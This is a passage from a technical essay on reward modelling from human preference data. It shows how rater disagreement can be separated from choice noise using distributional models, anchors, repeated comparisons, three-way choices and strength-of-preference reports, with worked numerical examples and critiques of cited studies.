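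Even when m is far from zero, the estimate depends on the assumption that weights are normally distributed. With a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1, 21% of raters have a negative weight, so a developer would report that about a fifth of raters dislike long answers. But every question would split exactly the same way if we replaced each rater who dislikes length, and one who likes it equally strongly, with two raters who guess. In that population, 58% of raters like length to varying degrees, 42% guess, and nobody dislikes it.

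The variance of the weights in this second population is 0.77. If the 42% were instead made up of two groups with opposite preferences, the variance could be arbitrarily large. The votes are therefore consistent with a variance of at least 0.77 and with between 0% and 21% of raters disliking length. Assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution gives a single value in each range.

When the data don't determine the variance even with a normal curve, a Bayesian model's estimate depends on its prior, the distribution the developer assigns to s before seeing any votes. Suppose m is 0 and one developer considers every s from 0 to 1 equally likely, while another considers every s from 0 to 10 equally likely. Every value of s implies even splits, so the votes leave both distributions unchanged. After a million answers, the first developer's average estimate is still 0.5 and the second's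 is still 5. The model may also report an interval around each estimate, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

The problem is less severe with several features. The spread of tastes for length can affect the votes even if the average weight on length is 0, as long as raters on average favor some other feature. Suppose every rater has a weight of 1 on accuracy, and weights on length have mean 0 and variance 1. If A is one unit more accurate than B and equally long, 73% pick A. If A is also three units longer, only 61% do, because some raters like or dislike length enough to outweigh the difference in accuracy. A hierarchical model can estimate the spread from this drop.

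Like the earlier test of doubling the difference in length, this inference works only if the noise stays the same size.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

Another approach attaches the spread to the answers instead of the raters. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed, a reward model predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer. The simpler of their two versions predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² and assumes that

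P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero. The other version divides utility into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each.

The variance is meant to capture what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's vote but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include who the rater is, the day of the week, the criterion the rater applies, and random errors in judging utility. The variance therefore combines rater heterogeneity and choice noise by definition. A developer can infer from an answer's high variance that votes involving it are hard to predict, but not whether the same raters would vote the same way again.

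Siththaranjan and colleagues' synthetic test doesn't separate rater heterogeneity from choice noise either. Options run from 0 to 1, and an option a below 0.8 has utility a. Above 0.8, the utility is either 2a or 0, with equal probability. The model correctly gives high variance to the options above 0.8. They note that this variance could represent irrationality or unobserved variables, and the votes would be the same in both cases.

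Setting the correlation to zero also makes the model predict too close a vote between equally long answers. If raters differ in their taste for length, long answers tend to have high variance. That taste adds the same amount to the utilities of two equally long answers, so it shouldn't affect the vote, but the model still adds the two variances.

The test on real data used HH-RLHF, where some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models without telling them which criterion applied. The table shows the share of variation in utility that the models attributed to hidden context:

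| Training data | Mean and variance | Evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11% | 37% |
| Harmlessness only | 23% | 47% |
| Both | 47% | 59% |

Both versions detected that something was missing when the researchers mixed the criteria. But their estimates for the same data were very different, 11% and 37% for helpfulness alone, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape.

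The variance can still be useful when its source is unknown. The researchers took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An ordinary model trained on both criteria did so 25.1% of the time. The model with evenly spaced values did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their average utility, but only 13.4% when it ranked them by the 1st percentile of each distribution, a pessimistic estimate. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The variance here reflected a conflict between criteria that the researchers had created. If it came from hasty raters instead, ranking by the 1st percentile would penalize answers merely for being hard to judge.

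The estimated means also need to be interpreted with caution, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility from comparisons alone. In their example, most students using a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. For the others, the information is extremely valuable. If all the students choose without noise, their comparisons show how many want the information but not how much it matters to them.

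### Adding anchors

The mean-and-variance model also leaves the scale and origin of utility undetermined, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, doesn't change any predicted probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix this by adding two labels for individual answers, called anchors, which record whether the answer's utility reaches a low threshold and whether it reaches a high one.

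Let z₁ and z₂ be the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds t₁ and t₂, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. An answer's standard deviation and mean are then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = t₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer reaches the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so σ = 1 and μ = 1. If the first probability were 97.7%, z₁ would be 2 and σ would be 0.5, but μ would still be 1.

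This settles the scale of the variance but not its source, because single ratings have the same ambiguity as single comparisons.

In the experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the anchors from model scores instead of collecting them from a group of raters. They scored each answer with an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model, and set the thresholds at two quantiles of the scores. Labels produced this way contain no information about how much people disagree, so that information had to come from the human votes.

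The extra labels improved the reward models. With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, the pooled fit scored 71.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the plain mean-and-variance model scored 73.2%. Versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the pooled fit's 59.3%. Across datasets, the plain model performed about as well as the pooled fit.

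Fang and colleagues credit the gains to identification and show that anchors weaken the strong correlation between estimated means and standard deviations. But the anchors also give the reward model another capable model's labels for which answers are good. A pooled fit with the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison.

### Raters with different amounts of noise

The models so far assume every rater is equally noisy. Other models try to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several of these, including Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability parameter for each rater to the logistic rule, and CrowdTCV, which does the same for Thurstone's model. Both give less influence to raters they estimate to be less consistent.

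In Crowd-BT, all raters share one set of utilities. A rater with reliability η reports the shared preference with probability η and the reverse otherwise, so the probability of picking A is

ηL(d) + (1 − η)(1 − L(d))

where d is the utility difference. If everyone has a reliability of 0.9, this equals 0.1 + 0.8L(d), the curve that the 90/10 population shares with attentive raters who sometimes guess.

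One answer per rater also gives almost no information about an individual's reliability. Suppose the developer gives η a prior equivalent to eight correct answers and two wrong ones, with a mean of 0.80. Agreeing with a clear shared preference raises a rater's estimate to 9/11, or 0.82, and disagreeing lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. The estimate depends only on the prior and whether the rater sided with the majority. Without a prior, the model could fit any data perfectly under any ranking by assigning a reliability of 1 to raters who agree with that ranking and 0 to everyone else.

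Economists have argued over a similar problem in mixed logit, their name for a logistic choice model in which people's weights vary. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale heterogeneity as differences between people in how much factors outside the model affect their choices, relative to factors inside it. Someone swayed more by outside factors, such as distraction or haste, is like the noisier rater described earlier, whose weights all look smaller.

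Some economists tried to estimate scale separately from tastes by multiplying each person's tastes by a random scale factor. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this can't work when utility is linear. If α is a person's scale and β the person's tastes, choices depend only on the product αβ, so giving α and β separate distributions only creates a new distribution for the product. If the new model fits better, it may be because that distribution is more flexible.

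They demonstrated this with data from a Danish study in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between travel routes. The routes differed in time and cost, and each person made up to eight choices. In the table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and the last column gives the estimated standard deviation of the logarithm of scale.

| Distribution of tastes | Separate scale factor | Log-likelihood | Estimated spread of scale |
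|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | No | −9,654.0 | |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | −9,347.3 | 2.08 |
| Lognormal, correlated | No | −9,326.7 | |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | Yes | −9,326.5 | 1.86 |
| Lognormal, correlated | Yes | −9,323.9 | 0.12 |

With normal tastes, adding a scale factor greatly improves the fit, but this may be because the product of a normal and a lognormal variable has a more flexible shape than a normal one. Earlier researchers would have taken the improvement as proof that people differ in scale. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the last three models allow the same distributions of αβ. They fit almost equally well, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining differences to simulation error. Yet the estimated spread of scale is large in one of these models and indistinguishable from zero in another.

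This is strong evidence against taking the scale factor literally, and the problem remains even with several linked answers per person. Repeated answers can show that a rater is inconsistent, but not whether this is because the rater cares little about the difference or reads carelessly.

Hess and Train explain that the mistake is easy to make because differences in scale cause a person's weights to be large or small together, but so do some tastes. Buyers of appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. Similarly, raters who want thorough answers may put large weights on both length and detail. The usual models with a scale factor have only one parameter for correlation, so it absorbs correlation from every source. A model with ten weights and unrestricted correlations has 45 such parameters and can represent scale differences along with other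 sources of correlation, but it can't isolate them.

Hess and Rose recommend explaining scale with other measurements. For example, a developer could record how long each rater spends reading, though people who dislike long answers may also read them faster.

### What developers should disclose

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers who claim to serve diverse users should report how far their data support the claim. It simulates logistic raters in two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A model fitted to the pooled comparisons has weights near zero and a mean squared error of 0.008 for the population, but 0.06 to 0.07 within each subgroup. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the typical error is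 about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for a subgroup.

A second simulation varies how much the subgroups differ. As the difference grows from 0 to 3 on the paper's scale, the ratio of within-subgroup error to overall error rises from 1.08 to 4.32. When the subgroups differ this much, a developer who checked only the overall error would miss most of the error within them.

These simulations show that a pooled fit can hide disagreement, but they don't test whether a mixture model could recover it. The paper's claim that no amount of pooled data can identify conflicting subgroups is too broad. It holds for equal-sized subgroups with exactly opposite preferences, but Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that many subgroups that conflict in other ways can be identified.

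The paper proposes four disclosures:

- the composition of the subgroups
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty
- the size of the identification gap
- how much the results change with different prior assumptions about the mixture

The first will often be impossible, because many datasets have no information about who the raters were. The last is the easiest, since it only requires refitting the model with other priors, shapes or starting points. For the normal model of length, a developer who did this thoroughly would report that between 0% and 21% of raters dislike long answers, instead of reporting 21%.

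## Asking the same rater more than once

Thurstone described one observer who judges a pair many times, and a group whose members each judge it once. Comparing the two cases on the same question separates choice noise from persistent disagreement, and requires only a second answer from some raters.

As before, we score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and m is a rater's average answer. When a rater answers twice, the product of the two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If the first answer has no influence on the second, this product averages m² for that rater. Averaging over raters and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m, which is τ:

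average product of a rater's two answers − μ² = τ

The left side is the covariance between first and second answers. Saravanan and colleagues, who prove this result, also express it as rates of disagreement:

two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2

a rater's two answers differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2

The gap between the two rates is τ/2. Suppose two randomly chosen raters disagree 40% of the time, and two answers from the same rater differ 15% of the time. The total variance is 2 × 0.40 = 0.8, the choice noise is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, and τ is the remaining 0.5, so about 63% of the variance is persistent. This share is the correlation between raters' first and second answers, which psychologists call test-retest reliability.

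The calculation makes no assumption about utilities or the shape of the noise, so it can separate populations that single comparisons could not, even with logistic noise. For example, repeats distinguish three earlier populations that split identically on every question. At a utility difference of 2 for raters with weights β, the figures are:

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater's answers differ | τ |
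|---|---|---|---|
| 90% β, 10% opposed | 31.4% | 21.0% | 0.21 |
| 80% β, 20% always guess | 31.4% | 26.8% | 0.09 |
| All β, each guesses one time in five | 31.4% | 31.4% | 0 |

Both rates are needed, because a rater who always gives the same answer may share a firm preference with everyone else, in which case τ is 0.

### When the second answer depends on the first

If the first answer does influence the second, the covariance equals τ plus the average covariance within raters, and we can't separate these terms using the two answers alone. Memory makes the second term positive. If a quarter of raters in the example above recall their first answer and repeat it, all of the observed 15% disagreement comes from the other three quarters, whose answers differ 20% of the time. The true τ is then 0.4 rather than 0.5. If every rater were guessing, the same amount of recall would produce an apparent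 τ of 0.25.

Fatigue has the opposite effect. If a fifth of second answers are guesses from tired raters, the covariance falls by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. Learning can also lower the covariance if raters come to weigh the options differently. It can also shift all raters in the same direction, for example when they notice an error on second reading. In that case the developer should subtract the product of the two occasions' averages instead of μ², or the shift will distort τ.

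Even asking raters for their reasons can change their preferences. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. When asked to explain their views on whether a patient's dependents should matter, two participants changed them. A developer who asks for explanations between repeats may therefore be measuring the effect of explaining.

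Paying raters for consistency could also make their repeated answers dependent on each other. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring raters by having them label the same item twice, since differences between people can't affect the result, and it considers contracts that depend on the agreement rate. That makes sense as a check on effort, but a rater who knows about the bonus has a reason to write down earlier answers, and repeats copied from notes would be useless for estimating τ.

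A longer delay reduces recall but gives preferences more time to change. One solution is to use two delays, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) does. Participants compared pairs of kidney patients in up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and the patients' left-right positions, which makes repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 404 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

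Suppose a rater's answers differ 10% of the time within a session and 15% of the time across sessions, while different raters disagree 40% of the time. The covariance between a rater's answers is then 0.6 within sessions and 0.5 across them. Of the total variance of 0.8, 0.5 lasts across sessions, 0.1 lasts only for a session, and 0.2 is noise from one answer to the next. The 0.1 could be mood, but some of it could be memory, because people recall an answer from ten minutes ago better than one from three days ago.

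### True-and-error models

Psychologists often analyze repeated choices with true-and-error models, which Birnbaum has advocated. In the simplest version, every rater has a true preference on each question and reports the opposite with probability e < 1/2. Errors on different occasions are independent, so a rater's two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e).

In the example with rates of 40% and 15%, e is 8.2%. The overall split is 72 to 28 in favor of A, and correcting it for errors implies that 77% of raters truly prefer A and 23% truly prefer B. This estimate is more specific than τ, but it assumes that everyone has a preference and errs equally often. A population in which 57% always pick A, 13% always pick B and 30% guess would give the same pairs of answers in the same proportions. The developer could therefore estimate that either 23% or 13% of people prefer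 B, depending on which assumption they make.

A third answer from each rater would help distinguish the two populations. Among raters whose three answers don't all match, 72% give two As and one B in the true-and-error population, compared with half in the population with guessers. A few hundred raters would be enough to see the difference. A third answer still wouldn't show whether the 30% are torn between the options or have no answer.

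The models are more informative when raters answer several related questions twice. Suppose each rater compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, and errs 10% of the time. Someone who truly ranks the options ABC will give a circular pattern 9% of the time, but the same circular pattern in both rounds only 0.7% of the time. Someone whose true preferences are circular will report them without error in both rounds 53% of the time. Repeating the questions therefore addresses Birnbaum's objection that the triangle test can't tell consistent rankers from circular ones.

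True-and-error models usually allow true preferences to change between sessions but not within one. They also treat any consistent response as a true preference, even if the rater misread the question the same way twice. One check compares how many raters switch from A to B with how many switch from B to A. These numbers should be about equal, and an imbalance suggests learning or drift. But the check can't detect whether raters are remembering their earlier answers, because that reduces both numbers equally.

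### Two different questions

Asking each rater a second, different question avoids most of the problem with memory and can reveal much more about raters' types than repeating the first. Two equal camps, one preferring long answers and the other short ones, split evenly on every length question, just as guessers do. But if each rater answers two length questions, with a utility difference of 2 on each, 79% of them will pick the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times, compared with 50% of guessers.

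Asking each rater two questions can also show which preferences go together. In an earlier example, the splits could not show whether the raters who wanted long answers also wanted formal ones or casual ones. Now each rater answers one question about length and one about formality, with the same noise. The two choices match if a rater picks long and formal, or short and casual. They will match 79% of the time if the raters who want long answers also want formal ones, and 21% of the time if those raters want casual ones.

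Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of types under linear utility. Their proof builds on the earlier result that single answers identify the odd moments of the weights but not the even ones. Any even product of weights can be split into two odd ones. For example, β₁² is β₁ times β₁, and β₁³β₂ is β₁³ times β₂. One answer to a random question, multiplied by a suitable function of that question, gives an unbiased estimate of any odd quantity for that rater. Two answers give two such estimates for the same rater, and multiplying them gives the even quantity. In the simplest case,

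average of Q(q₁, q₂) × q₁ᵢ × q₂ⱼ = c² × E[βᵢβⱼ]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the feature differences of two independent random questions, q₁ᵢ is the i-th entry of q₁, and Q is the share of raters who pick the first answer both times. As before, c is the constant from the formula for the average rater. Since every rater's weights have length 1, the full set of moments determines the distribution.

The second moment is the most useful in practice because it shows which answers divide raters. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the number of raters needed to estimate it grows only in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε the acceptable error, just as it does for the average. For the fourth moment with ten features, the upper bound on the number of raters needed scales with d² = 100 if each rater answers four questions, but with (d + 1)¹⁴, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, if each answers two.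 These bounds are for Ge and colleagues' estimators, and better methods may exist, but a study should not rely on two answers per rater to map a whole population.

The main proof assumes that raters choose without noise. An appendix extends it to noisy choices, provided that the developer knows the curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities, the curve is symmetric (as the logistic curve is), and a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's type. As with the average, the result does not cover populations in which some raters are noisier than others.

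Noise leaves the distribution identified but makes it much harder to estimate. With ten features, feature differences of length 1 and logistic noise, a typical rater picks the answer they prefer only about 56% of the time. Compared with the noiseless case, the same estimators would need about 28 times as many raters for the average and about 780 times as many for the second moment. Questions with larger feature differences would reduce the number of raters needed.

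Asking each rater two different questions can provide some information about persistent disagreement without assuming linear utility or a known noise curve. If a rater's answers are independent given the rater, any covariance between them comes from persistent differences between raters. The covariance can't exceed the square root of τ₁ × τ₂, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the persistent disagreement on each question. A covariance of 0.3 between two length questions therefore means that τ is at least 0.3 on at least one of them. This could be the most practical test for existing data, because it needs linked answers but no repeats. A covariance of zero doesn't rule out persistent disagreement, since the two questions may involve unrelated tastes. If raters answer both questions in one sitting, a passing mood can also produce covariance.

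### How often raters agree with themselves

Direct measurements on chatbot answers are scarce. The closest match to ordinary preference data is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its ten participants preferred the same answer on both occasions in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a plausible range of 57% to 77% for the true rate, but the uncertainty is larger because there were only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so the preference may have reversed in fewer than 32% of comparisons.

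If all of them did switch, choice noise would be 0.64, leaving at most 0.36 for τ even on evenly split questions. The study can't give τ itself because each participant judged answers to their own past queries, written with or without their personal details, so there is no measure of how often different people disagree on the same pair. Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better.

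Ghafouri and colleagues report that, in PRISM's ratings data, the same person's scores were inconsistent on about 20% of near-identical items, but that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of theirs. Both figures can be right only if consistent raters contributed far more of the items, or if the median leaves out raters who were never inconsistent. The 20% figure describes the data better, but it is little guide to how consistent a typical person is.

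The other dataset, PluriHarms, has no exact repeats, but it contains three pairs of prompts that express the same request in different words. Among 281 cases in which one person scored both versions for harm, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% and more than 30 points apart in 17%. These differences combine noise with sensitivity to wording. A change in ratings also does not necessarily change a choice, because someone who lowers both answers' scores by 20 points still prefers the same one.

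Difficulty probably explains part of the variation. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people to make the same medical triage decisions in ten sessions over two weeks. The stability of their answers was related to response time and, more strongly, to how difficult they found the comparison. A developer who measures noise only on easy questions will therefore underestimate it on close ones, where it matters most to know why raters disagree. Models trained on different sessions also made significantly different predictions, so some participants may have changed how they decide.

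Few public datasets would allow this check. PRISM and PluriHarms both link each rater's ratings, and PRISM happens to contain some repeats. The dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* links dozens of comparisons to each rater, which would suit the test with two different questions. Arena's large vote log omits the prompts and answers, so nobody can tell whether a voter saw the same comparison twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output again.

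### How many repeats are enough

Suppose a developer will personalize the model on questions where τ exceeds some threshold and average the answers on the rest. Saravanan and colleagues give a number of repeat pairs per question that guarantees the right decision on every question:

repeat pairs per question ≥ (32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

Γ is the margin, the smallest distance between any question's τ and the threshold. Q is the number of questions, and δ is the acceptable probability of at least one mistake. For a margin of 0.1, 100 questions and a 5% chance of error, this gives 3,200 × log(12,000), or about 30,000 pairs per question. The guarantee also requires about 120,000 single answers per question to estimate μ. The total for all 100 questions is about 3 million repeat pairs and 12 million single answers.

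These numbers are sufficient but much larger than necessary. The proof uses only the fact that answers lie between −1 and +1, and it requires errors smaller than half the margin, although the full margin would do. With the exact variances and a normal approximation, about 2,000 pairs and 2,000 single answers per question would be enough even in the worst case. For a single question with the 40% and 15% rates, a threshold of 0.4 and a 5% chance of error, about 170 pairs and 1,000 single answers would be enough.

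With few single answers, the developer should also correct the estimate of τ for bias. The square of the estimated μ is larger than μ² on average, so the estimate of τ is too low by an average of (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of single answers. On an evenly split question with ten single answers, the estimate is 0.1 too low on average.

Most developers have thousands of prompts and could not afford even 170 repeats on each. They can instead estimate the average τ across questions. One way is to give each question to two raters and have one of them answer it again later. The average τ is twice the difference between how often the two raters disagree with each other and how often the repeat rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. If those rates are 40% and 15%, then 1,000 questions would put the average τ at 0.5, give or take 0.07. With 75 questions, as many as in the three-day retest,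 the margin would be 0.26.

The developer has to compare raters within each question. Suppose everyone firmly prefers answer A on half the questions and answer B on the other half. If the developer pools all the questions and correlates raters' first choices with their repeat choices, the correlation will be perfect because the questions differ, even though the raters all agree.

An average can also hide where raters disagree. A τ of 0.1 could mean mild disagreement on every question, or complete and lasting division on a tenth of them. Grouping questions by topic, or by how close the vote was, would help distinguish these cases. Each group needs its own repeated questions, so a developer with 1,000 of them could compare a few broad topics but not hundreds of narrow ones.

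## Single answers that carry more information

A developer can repeat comparisons only with raters who come back, and visitors to a public website often don't. A developer who can reach each rater only once can still collect more than a choice between two answers. The rater could choose among three answers, say how strong the preference is, or decline to choose, and the developer could record how long the rater took.

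### A choice among three answers

Suppose a rater sees answer A next to B and C, which have the same features as each other. If A's utility exceeds theirs by t, the logistic choice rule for three options gives

P(rater picks A) = eᵗ / (eᵗ + 2) = L(t − log 2)

This is the two-option curve shifted sideways by log 2, or about 0.69, so it lacks the symmetry that made opposed types cancel. At t = 2, a rater picks A 79% of the time, and a rater with the opposite weights picks it 6% of the time. An even mix of the two picks A 42.5% of the time, while guessers pick it 33.3% of the time. If A is the only long answer, most raters who love long answers pick it, but those who hate them split their votes between B and C.

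For small t, the curve is

L(t − log 2) = 1/3 + 2t/9 + t²/27 − t³/81 − …

The t² term was missing with two options. If A differs from the others by x in one feature, averaging over raters gives

P(x) = 1/3 + 2E[β]x/9 + E[β²]x²/27 − …

The slope at x = 0 therefore gives the average weight, and the curvature gives E[β²], the missing part of the variance. For example, if half of raters have a weight of 1 on length and half have −1, an answer that is 0.5 units longer than its two rivals gets 34.2% of the votes. This exceeds a third by 0.00895, so the estimate of E[β²] is 27 × 0.00895 / 0.5², or about 0.97, close to the true value of 1.

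Bajari and colleagues prove that with three options, every derivative at zero is nonzero. If A has J rivals, the numerator of each derivative is J times a polynomial in J with whole-number coefficients, the first and last of which are 1 or −1. The only whole numbers that can make such a polynomial zero are 1 and −1. A derivative can therefore be zero only when A has a single rival, and in that case every even derivative is zero. With two or more rivals, all the moments of β follow, and they determine the whole distribution of weights.

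Chidambaram and colleagues apply this theorem to preference learning. Each rater only needs to pick a favorite out of three, without ranking the other two. The earlier conditions on utility, features, extreme weights and the assignment of questions still apply.

Asking raters to choose among three options can distinguish a population in which 90% have weights β and 10% have −β from one in which 80% have β and 20% guess. If β gives A a utility 4 higher than each of the other two options, A gets 86.9% of the votes in the first population and 83.8% in the second, and about 800 answers would be enough to tell them apart. But three options, like two, can't distinguish the second population from one in which every rater has weights β and guesses one time in five.

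### A test with artificial personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues repeated their personality simulation with three phrases to choose from instead of two, again with one answer per simulated user. The table shows how often the best model for each personality favored the phrase that users chose. The last column is the average weighted by the personalities' population shares of 30%, 30% and 40%.

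| Method | First personality | Its exact opposite | Unrelated personality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| One model per personality, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy for the unrelated personality fell by 1.7 points. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the three-option version as the most accurate, which is true on average, but even the pooled fit did better for the unrelated personality. The two-option methods probably fit that personality so well because the opposed users' choices cancel out in their data.

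For the opposed personalities, adding a third option closed only about a fifth of the gap to models trained with known types, though those models also had more data. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three. A cruder method, which groups users by the text of their prompts and chosen phrases, also gained about 1.5 points on the opposed personalities with a third option. The simulated users followed the logistic rule exactly, so the experiment could not test that assumption.

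### Correlated utilities and longer rankings

A third option also helps when answers have no known features. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that the utilities of a fixed set of answers follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that choices between two answers never determine the correlations between utilities, but choices among three do.

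Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have the same average utility and the same variance. Raters then split evenly between any two of them, however the utilities are correlated. If the utilities are independent, each answer wins a third of three-way choices. Now suppose the utilities of A and B have a correlation of 0.8 because both answers are long, while C's utility is independent. Raters who like long answers divide their votes between A and B, so C wins 43% of three-way choices and A and B win 29% each.

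In this model, a rater has a single set of utilities for each choice and picks the option with the highest one, with no separate term for noise. The utilities of A and B could be correlated because some raters always like long answers, or because each rater likes them on some days and not on others. Three-way choices identify the correlation but not how much of it comes from stable preferences.

Some mixtures need longer rankings. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the logistic rule to rankings. In this model, a rater picks a favorite from all the answers, then a favorite from the rest, and so on. Rankings of m answers cannot identify every mixture of k types when m is at most 2k − 1, so rankings of three answers may not be enough to identify a mixture of two types.

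Li and colleagues give an example with consistent raters. In one population, half rank four answers ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Rankings of any three answers have the same distribution in both populations. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. This is compatible with the three-option theorem because the theorem uses shared features to connect different questions, whereas the example has one set of answers with nothing to connect them.

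Their remedy is to have a language model write extra answers and to place these at the bottom of every ranking. They prove that these longer rankings identify the mixture, but the proof assumes that we know how often each answer, including the generated ones, would reach the top places. In practice no rater judges the generated answers, so these answers can't add information about how raters differ.

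The method nevertheless sorted rankings into types much more accurately than earlier methods. On UltraFeedback, where the "types" are four scoring criteria rather than people, it sorted 70.9% of rankings correctly, compared with about 27% for EM-DPO and two other mixture methods. On Persona, which contains pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, it sorted 57.1% correctly, compared with 18% to 20% for the others.

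The Persona figure is too high to come from the choices alone. A choice between two answers has only two outcomes, so a method that uses only the choice can guess at most two of the 12 profiles for each question. If the profiles are equally common and see the same questions, the method can't be right more than one time in six. The text of the prompts or answers must have contained clues to the profiles, which real single-comparison data may lack.

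The generated answers were also not the main source of improvement on UltraFeedback. Without them, the method's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, still far above EM-DPO's 59.3%.

### Raters who never waver

Adding a third option or asking for a full ranking cannot distinguish logistic noise from consistent differences between raters. In an earlier example, six groups of consistent raters produced the same choice rates as noisy raters who all had utilities of 1.39 for answer A and 0.69 and 0 for the other two answers. Of every 105 consistent raters, 60 (4/7) rank A first, and the logistic rule gives each noisy rater the same 4/7 chance of picking A from all three.

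Complete rankings also have the same distribution in the noisy and consistent populations. A noisy rater puts A first with probability 4/7 and then B ahead of C with probability 2/3, so the ranking ABC has probability 40/105, exactly the share of consistent raters who hold it. A consistent population can match any population of logistic raters in this way, for any number of options, because each rater's random shocks can be drawn once and kept for every answer.

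The three-option theorem therefore identifies the distribution of weights only if the developer treats everything else as noise. If some raters have a lasting taste for dry humor and no feature measures it, that taste becomes part of the model's choice noise. A better set of features would reduce this error, but the developer can't tell from single answers how large it is.

### Strong and slight preferences

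Many forms ask whether the chosen answer is much better or only slightly better. Ge and colleagues show how informative this can be. In their model, a rater's weights and the feature difference q both have length 1, and the rater reports a strong preference for the first answer if

weights · q ≥ h

where h is a threshold between 0 and 1. They prove that for almost every h, one such report per rater identifies the entire distribution of types.

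An ordinary comparison has h = 0, so a rater and their exact opposite always choose different answers. With a higher h, both can report no strong preference for the first answer. Suppose half of raters care only about getting long answers and the other half only about getting short ones. If two answers differ only in length, half of raters report a strong preference for the first. If the answers differ only in their use of tables, nobody does. Ordinary votes would split evenly in both cases.

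The theorem holds for "almost every" threshold because each moment beyond the second has a few thresholds at which the calculation divides by zero. With three features, for example, the third moment can't be recovered at a threshold of 0.447. A threshold close to one of these values would make the estimates unstable, and Ge and colleagues leave open how many raters a developer would need. The average and second moment, which are enough to find divisive answers, have no such thresholds.

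The proof also assumes that raters make no errors. Ge and colleagues extend their results to noisy choices only for ordinary comparisons, but Bajari and colleagues' theorem can handle noisy reports of strong preference when the noise is logistic. The theorem covers any known smooth curve whose derivatives at zero are all nonzero. A noisy rater with threshold h reports a strong preference for A with probability L(β·x − h), and this curve meets the condition for almost every positive h. At h = log 2, it is the same curve as for a choice among three. If everyone has the same threshold, the developer can measure it from how often raters report a strong preference between two answers with identical features.

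People probably don't all mean the same thing by "strongly", though. Without noise, someone with a weight of 1 on length who says "strongly" from a utility difference of 1 will answer exactly like someone with a weight of 2 and a threshold of 2, so the developer can't tell whether a rater has stronger preferences or a lower threshold. The developer could still detect opposed camps if the questions varied enough in both direction and size, because the reports would determine the distribution of each rater's weights divided by that rater's threshold.

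When choices are noisy, differences in raters' thresholds can also distort the estimated spread of tastes. Suppose all raters have a weight of 1 on length, but half have a threshold of 0.5 and half have a threshold of 3. A developer who assumed a single threshold would estimate the variance of the weights at −0.19. A variance can't be negative, so this estimate would reveal the mistake. If the weights really did vary, the same error could make them seem to vary less, and the developer might not notice.

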